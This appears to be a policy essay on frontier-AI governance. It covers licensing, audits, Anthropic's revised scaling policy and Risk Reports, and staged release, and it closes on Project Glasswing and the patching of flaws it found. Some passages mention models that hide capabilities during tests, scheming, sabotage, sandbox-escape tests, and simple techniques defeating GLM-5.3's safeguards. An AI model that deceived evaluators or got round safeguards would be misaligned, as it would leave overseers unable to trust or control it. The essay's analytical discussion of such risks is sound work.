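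Anderljung and colleagues would give the decision to a regulator. They observe that fines for breaking safety standards come after the fact, and describe licensing as more preventive. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company must properly test a drug before selling it. Because harm can come before release, they also consider licences for development, which might require security against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. The United States already controls some research. Experimental aircraft need special certification before anyone tests them, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

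Anderljung and colleagues also sketch what a developer should do after an assessment. If the results are inconclusive, the developer might release the model but monitor it especially closely for, say, 12 months. If the model poses severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence, the developer should withhold it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it. They thought licensing was excessive for the models of 2023 and reserved it for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other regulation could not handle.

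By 2026 the proposals had turned to mandatory audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. The proposed audits would examine the models a company sells, its internal use of its models, and its safety decisions. But an audit by itself only produces information, so a company could publish a damning report and still release the model.

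In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model if its risks were unacceptable. He modelled his proposal on the US aviation regulator. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain amount of training computation for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. OpenAI's proposal also includes a mandatory evaluation before release, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block the model. The final decision would therefore stay with the company, which is under pressure to release.

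A power to block a model only at release does nothing about harm that occurs earlier. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and proposed that governments should be able to block risky training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

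In an article for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, David Janků argues that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be sufficient. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, and a model that keeps learning after release could change until the original results no longer apply. He therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop at all, and to require safety guarantees before development begins. This proposal addresses model theft and internal use more thoroughly than any gate at release, but it is also the hardest to satisfy, because developers do not know how to guarantee the behaviour of a model they have not trained. A strict version would therefore work as a ban until the science improved.

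Other critics had doubted from the start that voluntary frameworks would bind anyone. A month after Anthropic published its first policy, simeon_c (2023) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that such frameworks lacked core parts of ordinary risk management and let companies oversell what they delivered. The post proposed renaming them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" so that policymakers would not mistake them for something stronger. Some commenters on Hubinger's post wanted Anthropic to define its higher safety levels immediately, fearing that if it waited, it would choose whatever standard it could meet by then.

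Some supporters of the frameworks accepted part of this. Paul Christiano, who helped refine the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that good policies could dramatically reduce risk and that even Anthropic's preliminary policy made a pause more likely. But he did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation. He and the critics both wanted governments to act, but they disagreed about whether voluntary policies would prepare the way for regulation or give governments an excuse to delay it.

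### The objection that developers can withdraw a model

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own machines, so people overstate the case for early decisions when they claim that nobody can control a dangerous model once it exists. Amodei's proposal depends on withdrawal being possible, since a government could not otherwise reverse a release.

A developer can still try to control a dangerous capability once it exists, but control is then more expensive and less certain, and it depends on conditions the developer had to secure beforehand. The developer must still hold the only copies of the weights, notice the problem in time, and be willing to lose the revenue. Even then, shutting down a model only prevents further use, and someone planning an attack keeps any instructions the model has already given them.

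Anderljung and colleagues argue for something close to this weaker claim. They advise developers to keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not publishing its weights until that appears sufficiently safe. They also warn against uses in which a sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous. Losing a model overnight could harm a hospital that relied on it for urgent decisions, so the developer or the government might hesitate to withdraw it. Collingridge described this kind of entrenchment, which could limit control over a model even if nobody had copied its weights.

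The case for a firm advance rule is strong for steps that cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights, and for training a model that the company could not protect from theft. It is weaker for a gradual release through the company's own servers, where developers can correct many mistakes and would learn less by waiting. Anderljung and colleagues themselves credit gradual releases with much of what developers have learned about the limits of their models.

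### The objection that early thresholds will be wrong

Amodei's essay of June 2026 also makes a good case against early rules. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Citing Collingridge's dilemma, he says that laws written then could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures, and Amodei called for binding tests only when he thought the risks had clearly arrived. But he also worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology, so waiting for clearer evidence had a disadvantage too.

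The early frameworks contain mistakes of the kind he describes, such as the self-replication threshold that Anthropic reduced to a checkpoint after a year. Pistillo points out an omission in OpenAI's first framework, written when GPT-4 was the company's latest public model. The framework did not cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Tests on later OpenAI models then drew attention to that ability.

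A wrong threshold that people trust can do more damage than no threshold. One commenter on Hubinger's post feared that the demand for concrete rules would lead researchers to measure whatever was easy to measure. They compared this to neuroscience, where researchers produce many precise measurements of reaction times and brain activity without agreeing on what attention is. A company could pass many such tests, and the public would feel safer than it should.

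Supporters of this position reply that a rule can be fixed in advance and still be open to revision, as long as the developer cannot revise it alone. Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to update requirements regularly through a technically informed process that includes independent experts and a wide range of interest groups. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies define "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Companies would then share a set of earlier warning signs that no single company had written.

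Hubinger accepted that some tests could not yet be written. He preferred to leave an acknowledged gap for the most dangerous models, because any test of understanding written in 2023 would be too easy to game. A commenter suggested filling the gap by stating in the policy what the future test must establish and who must approve it, for instance by requiring two of three named researchers to agree that it was good enough. This would commit the company to a procedure before anyone knew the content of the test.

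Hubinger's safeguards against setting a threshold too high are more mechanical. Developers would keep running the evaluations while training the next model, and strict limits would apply to how far that model could go beyond the last one shown to be safe. He concedes that this works only if capabilities grow somewhat continuously, since a very abrupt jump could carry a model past the warning point and the danger point at once.

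These replies answer much of the objection. They replace a guess about the right threshold with a decision about who may change it, which requires far less knowledge of future models. Erring toward caution is also easier to reverse in some cases. A developer that wrongly withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but it can't recall weights once they are published. Delay has drawbacks too, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that excessive regulation could hold back safety research along with other work.

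Revision also corrects only errors that somebody notices, so if nobody has imagined a danger, a committee will not add it to the list until something goes wrong. An outside body must also understand the technology well enough to disagree with the companies it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise may come to serve the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a more immediate problem with OpenAI's proposal, which sets a deadline for the government's evaluation. If CAISI lacked the staff and tools to finish in time, the developer could release the model without waiting for the result.

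## The case for flexible commitments and published risk reports

Anthropic's first policy committed the company, at least on paper, to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rests on the view that a company reduces risk more if it publishes what it knows about its models and stays free to decide how to respond. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite after joining Anthropic's staff in 2025, has given the fullest defence of this view. His critics include people who had taken the old policy as a promise, though some of them agree with him that it was a bad promise to make.

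### How the policy works

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so a company that pauses alone might only hand the lead to less careful ones. Its policy therefore lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry. These are the two lists in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in shortened form:

| Capability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
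|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
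| Sabotage by models that people rely on heavily | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the models will not make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Finish ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and audit its models' behaviour | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the developer's own staff and models with dangerous goals |

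RAND, a US research organisation, grades security by the attackers it can withstand. Level 4 security would protect a model's weights from theft by states.

The "strong argument" replaces the lists of required controls in earlier versions. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It admits that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and would eventually like third parties to decide.

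Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap turns the company's own plans into goals with dates. One goal in the May version (Anthropic, 2026) was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would outperform the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty. Another was to keep central records of AI development and have an AI model search them for signs of theft or sabotage. Anthropic says these are public goals against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. It promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

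Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. This includes any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If the absolute risk is significant, the company must say so, even when competitors' models make its own contribution small.

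Anthropic must get an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They may publish their criticisms, but Anthropic can make its decision before they finish, because they receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment.

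Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the most likely situation, where it has a close competitor with weaker safeguards.

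Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July 2026. Version 3.1 stated that the company could still choose to pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated research and required Anthropic to disclose every redaction. But it also let Anthropic show the complete report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

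### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed this language, and with it the implied promise to pause. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic also dropped the measures meant to preserve its ability to pause.

Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for capabilities beyond the next level. It removed the ASL-4 standards, although GovAI notes that the company had never clearly defined them. Security against theft by states became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped a requirement to explain, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyber operations from its list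 of risks without explaining why in the new policy.

The change affects Anthropic's commitments for future models and did not weaken any safeguard it already had. The company used to promise strong protections for those models and reserve the right to lower them if competitors fell short. It now promises less and will add more protections if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### Promises about an unknown future

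Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the company predicts the future well enough to choose the right one. If it chooses badly, the commitment can make the right action harder, and employees who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording without serving its purpose. In his example, Anthropic met the ASL-3 security standard by concentrating on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected many small improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

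Mowshowitz replies that anyone who wants to avoid a binding promise can make this argument. He reprints a challenge to Anthropic from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances become unfavourable.

Some people say they did rely on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. In 2023, Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic who found the conditions for a pause unclear. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy specified its limits, and that he had never claimed Anthropic would not move them.

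Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports version 3.0 but concedes that much of the 2023 text and many statements by staff made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. Karnofsky says Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression it gave.

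Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company to be held accountable for breaking a promise. These judgements are compatible because Karnofsky's argument supports making fewer promises in future, but doesn't settle what Anthropic owes people who joined the company, or stopped objecting to it, because of a promise it had already made. Breaking that promise also weakens the new policy, since the Roadmap and Risk Reports depend on Anthropic keeping its word too.

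### Goals within reach

Karnofsky credits the old policy with a partial success. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Researchers developed classifiers, and other departments then had to run them cheaply, respond to customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and make sure partner companies used them. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a public goal that its leaders supported, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

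The requirements for later levels did not have the same effect. According to Karnofsky, they were so daunting that staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. He concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and compares this to a runner who runs faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record.

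Mowshowitz doubts that missing an aspirational goal would embarrass a company enough to change its behaviour. GovAI finds the Roadmap more informative than the undefined standards it replaced, but objects that Anthropic both sets the goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic has met some of its goals and changed others. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed its jailbreak-finding system in October, almost three months early, after comparing it with bug bounties run since April. In May, the company had postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September to free staff for more general security improvements. It had also decided not to set a new goal for data retention because it thought other internal processes would create enough pressure. These changes may be sensible uses of the flexibility Karnofsky wanted,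 but an outsider cannot easily distinguish them from ordinary delay.

A company can also meet its goals and still be unprepared. In the May Roadmap, Anthropic thought it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target for broad security improvements was July 2027. Under the old policy, inadequate security at that point would have been grounds for a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly in the lead or if all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety. Otherwise it may continue but must discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report.

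### The grey zone

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk from its newest model was low. Nine months later, even after more research, including a laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone and expects companies to stay in it for a long time.

He thinks the early frameworks wrongly assumed a single line that a model would cross early enough for companies to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to convince governments. In his view, a company that paused in the grey zone would look alarmist, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. Anthropic similarly says that its internal uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

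GovAI's best reply is that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously, because the company would have given up revenue, and that this could have prompted others to act. GovAI does not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high and goes ahead anyway. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, likewise fears that without a threshold that can halt development, there will be a "frog-boiling" effect in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

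Karnofsky and GovAI disagree about how governments and competitors would respond to a pause, and neither offers much evidence. But even if Karnofsky is right that a pause would persuade nobody, a company still has to decide whether to release a model it cannot show to be safe. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic treated such a model as though it had crossed the threshold. This was practical in 2025 because Anthropic could implement the required safeguards. Karnofsky believed that implementing the next set would require a pause, possibly of several years, or severe limits on who could use the models.

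GovAI also argued that if Anthropic could not solve the problem alone, it should campaign harder for regulation. Since then Amodei has called for governments to have the power to block releases and risky training, which answers much of this criticism. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also announced plans in its October Roadmap for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

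### Pressure on the people who measure

Karnofsky's most serious criticism of the old policy is that it distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. Staff knew that if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

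This pressure can influence decisions more when tests are ambiguous. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that the decision depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

Critics accept that the pressure exists but draw a different conclusion. Mowshowitz cites a commenter, aysja, who argued that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure a capability that might trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed. Mowshowitz adds that the new policy lets Anthropic judge the strength of its own argument, and that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough.

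The first two Risk Reports allow a partial test of Karnofsky's claim that companies will be more candid when a bad finding does not force them to stop. In the February report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report with access to unpublished material. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report, but its own tests and other later evidence supported the conclusion.

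The August report contained more damaging information. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the human feedback platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The old policy had been in force for most of those eleven months, so a promise to keep safeguards in place had not ensured that they worked.

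Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating would have been much harder if it had triggered a pause. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming.

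Other changes suggest that some pressure remains. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. Since May 2026 it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the threat it has in mind. Crossing this threshold no longer leads to a compulsory pause, so fear of one cannot explain the change. The change may be an honest correction, but under the old wording Anthropic would have had to extend its safeguards if it decided that its models met the threshold.

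Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly reviewed the unredacted August report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested such a review but did not. Anthropic published a review by one of its own models, and that review criticised the company for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about alignment.

### Gates that someone else judges

The distortion Karnofsky describes arises when the people who measure a capability work for the company that will be penalized if they find it. Version 3.0 deals with this by removing the penalty. Another solution would be to keep the penalty and have someone outside the company do the measuring, much as drugs are judged by a regulator that does not lose sales when it rejects one.

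Even with an outside judge, the company would control much of the evidence, and could distort the result by withholding information or putting little effort into bringing out a model's full ability. The judge would need access to the model, the skill to test it independently, and income that does not depend on the company. METR's review shows how much independent testing can matter, since METR found errors in Anthropic's evidence and used its own tests to reach a conclusion.

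So the distortion argument applies mainly to gates that a company judges for itself. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are consistent with this, because under them third parties would decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Karnofsky says that if governments had the political will, he would favour a system modelled on drug regulation, in which developers have to make the case that their risks are low.

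His other arguments apply to outside judges too. A regulator could choose the wrong threshold, and it would face the same grey zone. It would have to decide whether developers must show that the risk of a model in that zone is low before releasing it, or whether they can release it unless the regulator shows that the risk is high.

GovAI considered three options for Anthropic. The company could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for competitors, which would encourage it to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its decisions. GovAI preferred the third option, and its view of version 3.0 became more positive after being rather negative at first. It still thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models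 with unacceptable risks, and it worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding the same transparency. It also suggested promises that Anthropic could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

A fourth option was to keep the pause and let an independent reviewer decide when it applied. Anthropic says no established organisations exist for this kind of review. GovAI replies that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. Karnofsky is more cautious, because the company would find it hard to rebut an unfair judgement in public without revealing confidential details. Even a fair and competent reviewer would not solve Anthropic's original problem, since a company stopped by its reviewer would still lose ground to competitors that had none.

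## The case for managing risk after release

A company that holds back a dangerous model while others continue gains time at most. Some developers and researchers conclude that how people use that time matters more than the halt. They would release models early and in steps, correct what goes wrong, and strengthen whatever a new capability threatens before the capability becomes common. OpenAI has defended a version of this position for years. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defend another version, which relies less on AI companies and more on the rest of society.

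### What tests miss and use reveals

Supporters of managing risk after release first argue that tests can be poor predictors of what happens outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool passed its developer's internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

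Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of how well the model could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Researchers gave the model five attempts at each of 50 categories of crashes. It did far better than earlier models, but almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. The researchers had also removed the browser's sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer. The result shows great skill at one stage of an attack, but not how much damage an attacker using the model could do to people with an up-to-date browser.

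Poor prediction alone does not justify release, because a test that overstates one danger may understate another. Supporters also have to show that use reveals what tests miss without causing unacceptable harm. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, the language model it began offering to customers in 2020, is some evidence for this. The company had worried most about disinformation, but in 2022 it reported that the misuse it had found included spam promoting dubious medical products.

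Observing how people use a model can also show that the best place for a safeguard is outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email provider can see who sent the message, how many copies went out and where the links lead, so its filters have a better chance of stopping the fraud.

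### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company cited the danger that it could produce disinformation and spam. OpenAI immediately published a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, the company and outside researchers studied how credible readers found the text and how well software could detect it. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

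The restriction had become much less effective before it ended, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University published a replica of the full model. They estimated that it would cost about $50,000 to train.

With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights and let selected customers use the model through its servers, so it could now monitor their use and close accounts. Staged release came to mean gradually opening a service to more people and uses. OpenAI later called its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from one to make the next safer. In 2023 it also argued that gradual releases let the public and governments adjust while the stakes are still fairly low.

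In a 2025 account of its approach to safety, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older view that artificial general intelligence would arrive at a single moment. The company now expected continuous progress, so the current system would be the best guide to the next one. Its Preparedness Framework still requires safeguards before release for some capabilities, so OpenAI does not rely only on correcting problems after release.

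Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has pledged $25 billion to "societal resilience" against the effects of AI.

GPT-2 is weak evidence that companies can safely release models first and fix problems later. The harms OpenAI feared were spam and false news, which usually do limited damage each time and leave people a chance to respond. A model that can break into computer systems may do serious damage before anyone notices.

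### The adaptation period

The adaptation period is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which society can harden its defences. The policy researcher Helen Toner has called it an "adaptation buffer". A capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after the first developer reaches it, and the idea depends on this.

The period might end when a follower catches up with the leader, and a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how long that would take. Suppose better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of *a* each year, and the follower has 1/*m* of the leader's computing power. The follower catches up after log *m* / log *a* years. With *a* at 2.8, the estimate Anthropic used in 2024, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 2.2 years. The calculation leaves out better training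 after the main run and any growth in the follower's budget, both of which would shorten that time.

A developer can somewhat lengthen the time before competitors match its model by protecting its weights and methods, but it cannot control how fast they work. Keeping the model entirely secret would waste that time, because defenders would have neither a warning nor the tool they need to find their own weaknesses. Supporters therefore want defenders to have access before the general public.

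An adaptation period of a few months could be useful against some dangers but almost useless against others, depending on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can sometimes write and distribute a patch in days, but an electricity company may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can change a control system. Preparing for a new biological threat can mean developing vaccines and building factories.

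### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce STABL, a nonprofit research organisation, and set out the views behind it. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than how fast the models improve.

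Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. The first, which includes many AI chief executives, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle to rapid change. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share this belief, so they focus on slowing the models down. The second group knows the obstacles well but treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to make the technology fit them.

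In medicine, for example, someone in the first group might expect AI to cure nearly all diseases within a few years. Someone in the second might reply that clinical trials take years no matter how quickly a computer proposes drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply but also want to ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

They base their approach to risk on the expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available. If they are right, keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them can't be the main defence, and making models behave well isn't enough on its own. They favour a broad set of defences and consider resilience the most neglected. Against cyberattacks, resilience would include fixing flaws faster, limiting how far an intruder can move through a network, and keeping backups to restore service.

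Slow organisational change can also weaken resilience, because defenders are organisations too. A hospital has to test a patch, schedule the work and keep treating patients, while a criminal group may need only one unpatched machine. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe would delay many of AI's benefits, and they may delay defence more than attack.

Organisations may also adopt AI faster than they learn to manage it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself. Their position is compatible with a capability gate, provided that someone uses the delay to prepare.

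### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far of giving defenders a head start. The company announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The *System Card* reports that the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks without human help. In outside testing, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed against a simulated industrial control system and could not find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

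Organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing got access to the model, which they could use only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* puts the original group at nearly 50 and reports that the company later invited about 150 more. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

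The partners worked with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. Anthropic monitored their use for prohibited uses such as building computer worms, high-risk work such as writing exploits, and common work such as looking for flaws. It did not automatically block any of these, because defenders also need to write exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous.

No written threshold required the restriction. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had dropped its references to cyber operations six weeks earlier. The policy required the company only to discuss how the model changed its risk analysis. Anthropic therefore acted more cautiously than its policy required, which is evidence that companies will not always release a valuable model. But it had not promised in advance to withhold such a model and could have ended the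 restriction at any time.

Anthropic restricted the most powerful cyber abilities for longer than other uses of such models. It later released a more capable model in two forms. The company describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as the version for trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company replaced its existing arrangements in October with three levels of access for vetted security professionals. Six months after the first announcement, its generally available models still blocked most cybersecurity work.

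The software developer Simon Willison supported the original decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He expected similar abilities to spread soon and thought the industry needed time to prepare.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 in August and at first withheld the weights, citing safety. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI says that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given this reason before. Zhipu AI had published the weights by early September. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

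Zhipu AI said it had added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's CAISI had also assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Attackers could now use capabilities close to those Anthropic had reserved for defenders.

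### How many flaws defenders fixed

Glasswing's first group of partners found flaws quickly, reaching more than 10,000 by early June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). But companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without telling anyone, so outsiders cannot calculate how many of these flaws the partners fixed.

Anthropic scanned open-source software itself, and there is a public record of that work. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review of that record by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) contrasts that count with the thousands reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project's code.

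The figure of 217 understates how many flaws were repaired. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's numbers with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had published patches for 629 flaws, including the 217 marked as fixed. The table gives the dashboard's figures for 2 November, as Cornelißen reports them.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's scans | 37,966 |
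| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Comparing the patches with all 37,966 findings would be unfair because maintainers could not fix flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. Some reports were also recent. VulnCheck's count of published findings rose from 2,736 to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November, although VulnCheck suspects that an error in Anthropic's record inflates the number of disclosures.

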